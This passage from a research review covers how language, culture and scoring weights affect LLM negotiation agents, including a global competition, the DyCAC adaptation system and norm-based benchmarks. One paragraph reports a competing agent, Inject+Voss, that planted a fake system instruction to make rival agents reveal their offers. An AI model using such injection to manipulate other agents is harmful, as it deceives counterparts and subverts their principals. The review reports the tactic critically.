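Models do not always become more accommodating in the languages of collectivist countries, as results from three Indian languages show. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games between pairs of older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Acceptance fell from 93.1% in English to 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. A smaller fall in Hindi was not statistically significant. Opening offers were also lower in Punjabi, at 38 out of 100 compared with 43 in English.

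Another game, in which a buyer and seller negotiate a price, is closer to the Korean experiment. The players reached agreement at least 97% of the time in every language, which left little room for an increase, and the split between buyer and seller did not differ significantly between languages. In a third game, in which players exchanged resources, they traded about 16% more in the Indian languages. Sinha and colleagues interpret this as richer exploration, but the two players' payoffs add up to 60 in every language, so the extra trading created no joint gain.

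The comparison with English is slightly uneven because agents in the Indian-language games were instructed to speak and bargain only in that language, while the English games had no such instruction. The ultimatum results changed little when Sinha and colleagues reworded the instruction or wrote it in each language's own script. Like Eom and Khandwekar, they caution that the behavior reflects patterns in the training text and is not evidence about how people negotiate.

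Language can evidently change how an agent bargains, but the direction of the change depends on the model, the game and the language. Designers therefore have to test an agent in each language whose effect they want to know, such as Gujarati.

### Warm agents, dominant agents and the cost of no deal

Korean-language sellers closed more deals but got less from each. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found the same pattern among agents with warm instructions. They held a competition in which people from around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. In the final round, each of 197 agents negotiated with every other agent, in both roles, over a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. The competition included 180,098 negotiations, counting a preliminary round.

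The organizers scored the value an agent claimed for itself, the value the pair created together, the number of messages needed, and the counterpart's subjective value (how the other side felt afterwards). GPT-4.5 also rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmly pressing one's own interests). The two ratings are separate, so an agent can score high on both.

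Warm agents reached more deals and left their counterparts with higher subjective value. In the two contract negotiations, where the parties could trade one issue for another, warm agents also earned more points, because fewer of their talks broke down. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less value and dominant agents claimed more.

The value of warmth therefore depends on what an agent gets when talks fail. In the contract negotiations, an agent that failed to agree got 500 points out of a possible 3,500. Suppose a warm agent closes 75% of its deals at an average of 2,100 points, while a cold one closes 55% at 2,500. The warm agent averages 1,700 points and the cold one 1,600. If both had another offer worth 1,500, the averages would be 1,950 and 2,050, and the cold agent would do better. The other side's alternatives matter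 too. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, tells Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even when the other side is disrespectful.

The ranking also depended on the counterpart's feelings. One agent, Inject+Voss, was among the best at claiming value. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it sent opposing agents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, including their best and final one. But it came in the bottom 12% for counterpart subjective value, which lowered its overall rank. Scoring agents only on value claimed would have rewarded this tactic.

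Some agents did well on both goal completion and relationship preservation. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations, which prepared systematically before making offers, also had the second-highest counterpart subjective value. MIT Sloan describes another agent, Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to put building rapport first and then use what it learned to claim as much value as possible. It reached deals, claimed value and left a good impression. Counterparts might have felt differently if they had known about the instructions, and any relationship score based only on the conversation has this weakness.

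On average, the 157 designers who entered both rounds wrote instructions that were less warm and more dominant after the first round's results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. The first round was a negotiation over price alone, so there was no joint value to create.

The designers chose their agents' instructions freely, so the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways, and warmth itself may not have caused the extra deals. The subjective value ratings came from AI counterparts. To check such ratings, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read human negotiators' transcripts and predict how they had felt. The model's ratings correlated with the negotiators' own at 0.576, accounting for about a third of the variation in how the negotiators rated themselves.

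The competition is also weaker evidence about culture than its international entrants suggest. Every counterpart ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the deal rates show what that model accepts before it ends a negotiation without a deal. The Korean experiment suggests that this limit may change with the language.

### An agent that adapts to its partner's culture

*Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents DyCAC, a system that tries to adapt to the other party's culture during the conversation. It adds instructions and a memory to an existing language model without retraining it. It describes culture using Hofstede's country profiles, each with six scores, including individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Because these national averages are a limited guide to any one person, DyCAC mixes several countries' profiles and revises the mixture at every turn.

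The model first lists facts, signs of the other party's mental state and cultural cues, such as indirect phrasing. It selects a few countries that seem to match, then gives each a prior (how plausible it is that the speaker comes from there) and a fit (how natural the latest remark would be for someone from there). The weights are

weight of a country = (prior × fit) / (sum of prior × fit over the selected countries)

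The system averages the countries' scores using these weights, and then blends in a direct reading of the speaker's style:

profile = (1 - λ) × country average + λ × direct reading

Suppose the first country has an individualism score of 90, a prior of 0.6 and a fit of 0.5, and the second has a score of 20, a prior of 0.4 and a fit of 0.25. The products of prior and fit are 0.30 and 0.10, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the country average is 72.5. If the direct reading is 40 and λ is 0.5, the final score is about 56.

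When the score is high (above 65), the agent frames choices in terms of "personal choice and individual benefit". When it is below 35, the agent stresses "harmony, reciprocity, and shared outcomes". At the score of 56, the agent balances personal benefit against the effect on the relationship. These directives affect how the agent presents a proposal. A separate plan determines what it does next and also draws on the memory.

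Dai and colleagues tested DyCAC on SOTOPIA with GPT-4o as the judge. Their table also includes MetaMind, a method that infers the other party's mental state but has no cultural profiles.

| Agent | GOAL | REL | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 7.39 | 3.24 | 3.56 |
| With MetaMind | 7.45 | 3.60 | 3.72 |
| With DyCAC | 7.93 | 3.33 | 3.80 |
| With DyCAC, cultural profiles removed | 7.77 | 2.98 | 3.61 |
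| Gemma4-26B alone | 7.76 | 3.23 | 3.67 |
| With DyCAC | 7.88 | 3.20 | 3.82 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, GOAL rose by 0.54 and REL by only 0.09, about 5% of the gain in the summed score. With Gemma4-26B, REL fell slightly. Still, the cultural profiles do seem to help relationships. Without them, the rest of the system raised the unaided model's GOAL to 7.77 but lowered its REL to 2.98. Adding the profiles brought REL back up to 3.33 and raised GOAL a little further.

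Dai and colleagues still measure success by SOTOPIA's unweighted average, even when the system has inferred that its partner cares most about harmony. MetaMind, which has no cultural profiles, has a higher REL score than DyCAC and would overtake it on Qwen2.5-7B if REL counted more than three times as much as each other dimension. MetaMind would be the better choice for a partner who wanted that weighting.

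It is also unclear what the system was adapting to. SOTOPIA's characters have no nationality, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the other party. In 70% of the conversations, the best-matching country changed more than twice. In one example, based on the prisoner's dilemma, the partner first talks about going free and resembles an American individualist, then becomes cautious and resembles a collectivist. A person's cultural background does not change that quickly, so the profiles probably work as labels for the partner's current tone. Adapting to tone may be useful in conversation, but it does not show that the agent can serve people from different cultures.

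Dai and colleagues also used CEDAR, a test of emotion recognition in seven languages where the correct answer depends on the culture. In the text-only version, DyCAC raised Gemma3-12B's average score from 31.4% to 41.9%. A method based on debate between two agents reached 41.4%, so most of the improvement does not require DyCAC's changing mixture of countries.

### Scoring local norms instead of goals

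Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, test agents against different standards in different cultures. Their 1,264 scenarios are set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, and each is based on a documented local norm, such as presenting a business card with both hands. The agent under test knows its social goal but not the norm. Its partner, played by Gemma4-31B, has a local identity and is instructed to grant the goal only if the agent follows the norm.

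After at most four turns, Gemma4-31B judges the agent and gives it a reputation score of 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it, or -1 for violating it. The score does not depend on whether the agent reached its goal. Liu and colleagues explain that following the norm does not guarantee success, which also depends on persuasion and the difficulty of the task.

They tested six small models on 50 scenarios per culture and repeated each scenario three times. One version of the agent had no memory. A second had a memory adapted from DyCAC and revised its notes on the partner's beliefs and desires at every turn. After each conversation, a third inferred norms from the transcript and reputation score and wrote them down. The table gives average reputation scores for two of the models.

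| Model and memory | China | France | Japan | New Zealand | Saudi Arabia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B, none | 0.01 | 0.22 | -0.05 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma4-E4B, notes every turn | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Gemma4-E4B, notes afterwards | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Llama3-8B, none | -0.29 | -0.13 | -0.27 | 0.18 | -0.15 | -0.13 |
| Llama3-8B, notes every turn | -0.42 | -0.23 | -0.35 | -0.03 | -0.10 | -0.23 |
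| Llama3-8B, notes afterwards | -0.21 | 0.07 | -0.18 | 0.17 | 0.01 | -0.03 |

Notes written afterwards gave all six models a statistically significant improvement, while notes revised at every turn made both Llama models worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent updates amplify passing noise, which may also be a risk for DyCAC's changing profiles. In new scenarios, the notes raised the score by 0.12 for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B. They also helped when the conversations took place in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic. In a small test with invented norms, such as showing children the respect normally due to elders, Gemma4-E4B's score rose from -0.42 to -0.03, so the improvement did not depend only on the model's existing knowledge of each country.

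The models generally did best in the New Zealand scenarios and worst in the Chinese and Japanese ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a bias in the training data, but some norms may also be harder to guess in four turns. Recognising a norm did not ensure that a model followed it. Most models inferred norms closer to the documented ones for China than for New Zealand, yet their reputation scores were much lower in China.

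The human checks are more relevant to culture than those behind the original SOTOPIA judge. People from each culture reviewed a sample of 100 scenarios and found 96% plausible and 90% free of stereotypes. Most of the problems were in the portrayal of Japanese women. Two evaluators checked 60 of the judge's decisions and accepted 92%. When Qwen3-32B served as partner and judge instead, they accepted 73%.

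Leaving out the goal avoids one bias but gives GOAL a weight of zero. An agent that presents its business card perfectly can get full marks even if it never asks for the meeting it came to arrange. The reputation score is also closer to SOTOPIA's social rules dimension than to REL, because a person can observe every formality and still leave the other party feeling cheated.

The scenarios cannot show how an agent should weigh norms against goals, because breaking the norm never helps the agent reach its goal. In ordinary life it sometimes does. A buyer may get the chair for $80 by pressing an elderly seller harder than local manners allow. Testing that choice would require scenarios in which rudeness can lower the price, with separate scores for the price and for the seller's view of the buyer.

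## Ways of choosing weights, and who should choose

Designers usually set weights by convention. Zhou and colleagues give SOTOPIA's seven dimensions equal weight. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools during a conversation, gives correctness a weight of 0.30, consistency, relevance and efficiency 0.20 each, and adaptability 0.10. Equal weights are simple and leave little room for manipulation, but they don't reflect what anyone in particular wants. Researchers who train agents may instead look for the weights that raise GOAL most, as Yu and colleagues did for Sotopia-RL, but relationships then count only to the extent that they help the agent reach its goal.

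Designers can also estimate weights from people's judgements, let the weights vary with the user or the context (Wang and colleagues vary them with the stage of the conversation), or publish the scores without a total. Estimating weights takes the most work, but it could show directly whether people in different countries want different weights.

### Estimating weights from people's ratings

The method predates language models. In the 1990s, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed it for spoken dialogue systems such as automated train timetable services. Users complete a task and rate their satisfaction, while researchers record how well the task went and what the conversation cost, for instance in utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. A regression then finds the weights that best predict satisfaction. With invented data for 16 users, Walker and colleagues obtained

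performance = 0.40 × task success - 0.78 × repair utterances

where both measures are in standard deviations. Repairs seem to matter twice as much as success, but, as with the survey coefficients, that depends on how widely each measure varies. In the invented data, the standard deviation is about 0.35 for task success, on a scale where 1 is complete success, and about 12.3 for repair utterances. A full point of task success therefore offsets about 18 repair utterances:

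(0.40 / 0.35) / (0.78 / 12.3) ≈ 18

Anyone who wants an exchange rate between GOAL and REL has to make the same conversion.

*Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied PARADISE to real users of the TOOT system. Speech recognition contributed most to their satisfaction, followed by task success and elapsed time. Walker and colleagues warn against reusing weights for other agents or tasks. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), experiments showed that PARADISE could not distinguish between groups of users. A single regression over all users produces one set of weights, so comparing countries requires separate weights for each.

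For social agents, people in several countries would read the same transcripts and rate GOAL, REL and overall success. Researchers would then fit, for each country,

overall success = constant + g × GOAL + r × REL

and g / r would be that country's exchange rate. The table gives invented average ratings of overall success, from 0 to 10, for four transcripts. For simplicity, it assumes that raters in all three countries agree on the GOAL and REL scores.

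| Transcript | Country X | Country Y | Country Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAL 8, REL 2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| GOAL 4, REL 2 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| GOAL 8, REL -2 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| GOAL 4, REL -2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

In country X, four more goal points raise overall success by 2.4, so the goal weight g is 0.6. Four more relationship points raise it by 1.6, so the relationship weight r is 0.4. The exchange rate is therefore 1.5, meaning that one goal point is worth 1.5 relationship points. In country Y, the same steps give weights of 0.4 for goals and 0.6 for relationships, for an exchange rate of about 0.67. People in X would narrowly prefer agent A (GOAL 9, REL -1) to agent B (GOAL 6, REL 3), while people in Y would clearly prefer B.

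In country Z, four more goal points add 2 to overall success if the relationship improved and nothing if it suffered. The regression would still produce weights of 0.25 for GOAL and 1 for REL, but those weights would not show the threshold. Researchers can detect such a threshold by adding a GOAL × REL term to the formula.

Real ratings would be messier, partly because some raters are more lenient than others. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found that more agreeable people gave a conversational agent higher ratings. Fitting a separate constant for each rater keeps this leniency out of the weights. Raters who liked a conversation may also score everything about it highly, which would make REL correlate with overall success even among people who care little about relationships. Having some people in each country score the dimensions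 and others score overall success would reduce this effect.

The transcripts also have to include conversations in which GOAL and REL scores diverge. If the two scores correlate at 0.9, the standard errors of the weights are about 2.3 times as large as with uncorrelated scores, and reaching the same precision takes about five times as many ratings. Finally, the question has to specify whose success the raters are judging. Someone who identifies with the buyer will probably give the price more weight than someone who thinks about both parties.

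No published study appears to have estimated such weights for social agents in several countries. *CultureConverse* (2026) comes close. Its 42 annotators, matched to regions in East and Southeast Asia, scored 1,250 simulated dialogues on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, naturalness, plausibility and typicality. They did not score overall success, goal completion or the relationship, and annotators for different regions read different dialogues.

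Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, estimated weights in several countries, but for ethical principles in AI systems rather than for goal completion and relationship preservation. They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature counts. The 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia generally put privacy, fairness and transparency first. Their priorities varied by country and by whether the system was for medicine, finance or education. The largest of four user groups, with 47% of participants, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility.

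The same technique would suit social agents. People could choose between an agent that gets the antique chair for $80 and leaves the seller annoyed, and one that pays $86 and leaves the seller pleased. Varying the prices would show how much people would pay for the seller's goodwill.

### Learning weights for groups instead of countries

Estimating weights by country assumes that countries are the right groups. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, derive the groups from preferences instead. Their algorithm uses comparisons in which a person states which of two behaviors better serves each value, such as safety or comfort, and which one they prefer overall.

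The algorithm learns one reward function per value from the separate comparisons, and everyone shares these functions. From the overall preferences it learns a set of positive weights for each group, which add up to 1:

group's reward = w₁ × reward for value 1 + w₂ × reward for value 2 + ...

It converts the rewards into predictions with the formula

P(a preferred to b) = exp(reward of a) / (exp(reward of a) + exp(reward of b))

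The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, adjusts the rewards and weights to fit, and repeats. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that can follow any group's weights and collects new comparisons of this policy's behavior. Its scoring rule gives higher scores when each group's weights predict its members' choices well and the groups differ clearly from one another.

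Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated environments with simulated people. In one, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives. Among 15 people with five different sets of weights, the algorithm found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two, and the groups' weights matched 96.8% of their members' preferences. In the other environment, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The algorithm sorted 28 people with 14 sets of weights into four to six groups and matched 90.8% of preferences. An earlier version, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, matched 91.5% and 77.1% in the two environments.

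These results show that the algorithm can recover weights that exist, but not that real people have such weights, because the simulated people were designed to rank behaviors by a weighted sum. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. The two judges of Hana's hinted refusal disagreed about what REL means, and an algorithm with a single shared REL reward would wrongly attribute their disagreement to a difference in weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future work cover individual meanings of each value, non-linear value systems and weights that depend on context.

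### How much preferences vary within countries

Groups that cut across borders make sense if people in the same country want very different things from AI, and large surveys suggest they do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between chatbot replies that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values on the two main dimensions. English replies from 21 language models were much more alike and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

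This uniformity makes weights hard to estimate, because people's choices show how much they care about a value only if the options differ on it. With ordinary sampling, a set of four replies included a traditional one 15% of the time. Asking a model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%, and Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Transcripts for estimating social weights would similarly need to include blunt refusals as well as hints, and hard bargains as well as generous ones.

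*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 21 now-old models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The ranking depended on who did the rating. Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, and Llama-7B fell seven places among those from Asia. Some of this is chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Even within the United States, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four or fewer on screen. Choosing a model entirely by American ratings would therefore still give many Americans one they would not have picked.

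Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them in general, and later how important each had been in a particular choice. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly, so the weights people state may differ from those inferred from their ratings.

Other surveys have found similar variation within countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports that differences between the nine countries it covered accounted for only about 5% of the variance in support for military AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), gender and education predicted people's requests just as well as cultural region did, and people with postgraduate degrees were less likely to ask for politeness.

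Countries still differ. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) converted the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 synthetic preferences between AI responses. In a test with five of the countries, a simple classifier identified a person's country from their survey answers 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is compatible with wide variation within each country, because small differences on many questions can add up to a recognisable national pattern. A weight on REL is more like a single answer, which nationality predicts much less well.

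### Negotiating a common standard

If countries want different things, a designer could look for a standard that all of them can accept. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this search in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*. They trained one agent for each of eight countries on about 150,000 examples derived from the World Values Survey, then had pairs of agents negotiate over contested questions. Each agent proposed guidelines, which scored well if they stayed close to its original position (consistency), resembled the other side's guidelines (acceptance) and did not repeat earlier proposals (novelty).

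After each round, the system computes how much weight each side should give each guideline so that neither could do better by changing its own weights alone. The negotiation ends when no new proposal improves either side's score. Across seven pairs of countries, the agents kept 56.4% of their original value positions when they negotiated, compared with 50.0% when they debated. Debates between the American and Thai agents drifted towards the American position, while the negotiated outcomes stayed closer to the middle.

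Avoiding that drift is useful, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that people in the two countries would agree. The acceptance measure depends on how well each model predicts the other's text, so it does not measure whether Thais or Americans would accept the outcome. The negotiation itself also depends on a fixed set of weights. Zhang and colleagues weighted consistency, acceptance and novelty 5:5:2, but a culture that prizes compromise might want acceptance to count for more.

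### For and against culture-specific weights

Supporters of culture-specific weights can argue that any fixed weighting reflects someone's priorities, so using the same weights everywhere is not neutral. If a tenant in Osaka has an agent write to the landlord, the landlord will judge the message by local standards, not the benchmark designers' idea of politeness, and the tenant will have to live with the consequences.

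Adapting may also serve people better. Agarwal and colleagues trained models on data from single countries and compared them with the original model. Evaluators in India and Japan picked the adapted model's response about 71% of the time. Evaluators in Brazil picked it 58% of the time, which could be chance. However, the evaluators were judging which response was more typical of their country's values, so they might still have preferred to use the original model.

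The main objection is that such weights stereotype people. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a user's age, education, occupation, continent and other details and had them predict the user's answers to the World Values Survey. For GPT-5.1, the profile raised the average correlation between predicted and real answers from 0.584 to 0.613. But the predictions understated how much users differed from their groups. For 80.8% of users, the predictions were closer to the group's typical answers than the user's own answers were, compared with about 50% in a human baseline.

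Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments. This reduced the 80.8% to 32.4%, but the predictions became less accurate than those made with no information about the user. Inferring people's values from how they talk, as DyCAC tries to do, may therefore reduce stereotyping without serving those people any better.

Culture-specific weights could also lock in a majority view that people in that culture still dispute. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States whether someone should follow a local norm or a personal preference. Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, so a norm that seems settled to outsiders may be disputed locally. Brazilians and Indians were also more willing to follow personal preferences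 themselves than they thought socially appropriate. Weights based on what people in those two countries consider appropriate would therefore be stricter than weights based on what they would do.

The people with the most to lose are those who want to be more assertive than their culture expects, such as a junior employee asking for a raise or a woman refusing a demand from her in-laws. An agent that softens the woman's refusal because of her nationality helps her in-laws. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues point out that matching some countries' views on gender could require a model to endorse unequal rights to work for men and women, so a representative answer can still be harmful.

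These objections are strongest against weights that a system assigns by nationality and much weaker against weights that users choose. If good national estimates existed, a developer could use them to set a default, ask users how hard the agent should push, and let their answers override the default. Many users would never change the default, though, so it would need to be mild. There is no good reason, on the present evidence, to set it by country.

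### When the parties want different things

The parties to a conversation may weight goals and relationships differently. Suppose an American's agent bargains with a Japanese seller. The seller is the best authority on whether she feels insulted, so the REL score should follow her standards. How much the insult should count against a good price is a separate question, on which the buyer and seller may disagree. If their standards differ, a benchmark that applies one country's standards to both questions gets at least one wrong.

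One way to choose weights is to follow the customs of the place where the interaction happens. Borah and colleagues found that the country where a scenario took place was a better predictor of whether people would follow the norm than the participants' own country. People seem to accept that a guest should adapt to the host. But an online sale between people in two countries has no host, and a rule that always favoured the local party would disadvantage immigrants in every negotiation.

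The problem is more serious when an agent acts for one user who has given it a goal. A buyer who asks for the chair at $80 has already expressed a priority. If, without telling the buyer, the agent pays $85 to please the seller, it spends her money to follow its developer's idea of good manners. She may even want an agent because it will bargain harder than she would dare to. But she can't consent to deception or humiliation on the seller's behalf.

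It seems reasonable to let users decide how much weight the goal gets relative to the relationship, within limits that protect the other party and that no user can remove. These limits should cover only lies, threats and insults, because a general duty to be warm would reintroduce one culture's manners into the scoring. Developers also have a reason to give the relationship some weight by default, because if every user picks the hardest bargainer, more negotiations will fail and both sides will be worse off.

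### Publishing rankings under varied weights

A benchmark has no user to consult, so its designers can more easily justify publishing the scores on every dimension and showing how the ranking changes as the weights vary. For two agents, they need only report the weights at which the agents tie. Agents A and B, for example, tie when GOAL has four-sevenths of the combined weight on GOAL and REL. For many agents, researchers can draw thousands of random weightings and report how often each agent comes first. An agent that comes first in 95% of them is a safe choice for almost anyone, while one that comes first in 55% suits only people with certain priorities.

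These percentages depend on which weightings researchers consider. If GOAL's share can be anything from 0 to 1, A comes first 43% of the time. If the share must lie between one-third and two-thirds, A comes first 29% of the time. Researchers therefore have to publish the range they used, and estimates from real raters would better justify it.

Such checks take almost no extra work once the scores exist. Zhong and colleagues ran a similar one on their own results, leaving out each of 11 categories of survey questions in turn, and the ranking of models never changed. Reports should also include the uncertainty in each score, because two agents can swap places under new weights just because they are nearly equal. Coarse scales also limit precision. The judges in *ToolTurns* must choose from five scores on each aspect, so the paper doesn't treat small gaps in the second decimal place as meaningful.

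Varying the weights cannot correct a biased judge, as Hana's refusal illustrated. A ranking that holds under all weightings may look like agreement between cultures when it only reflects the judge's bias. Repeating the test with scores from human raters in several countries would help distinguish the two.

Publishing a range of rankings also doesn't settle which weights to use in training. A developer could postpone that choice by training one policy that takes the weights as an input, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did in simulated environments. Users could then adjust the weights without retraining. For a conversational agent, the developer would first have to show that changing the weights has the intended effect, since doubling the weight on REL in Sotopia-RL produced an agent with a lower REL score.
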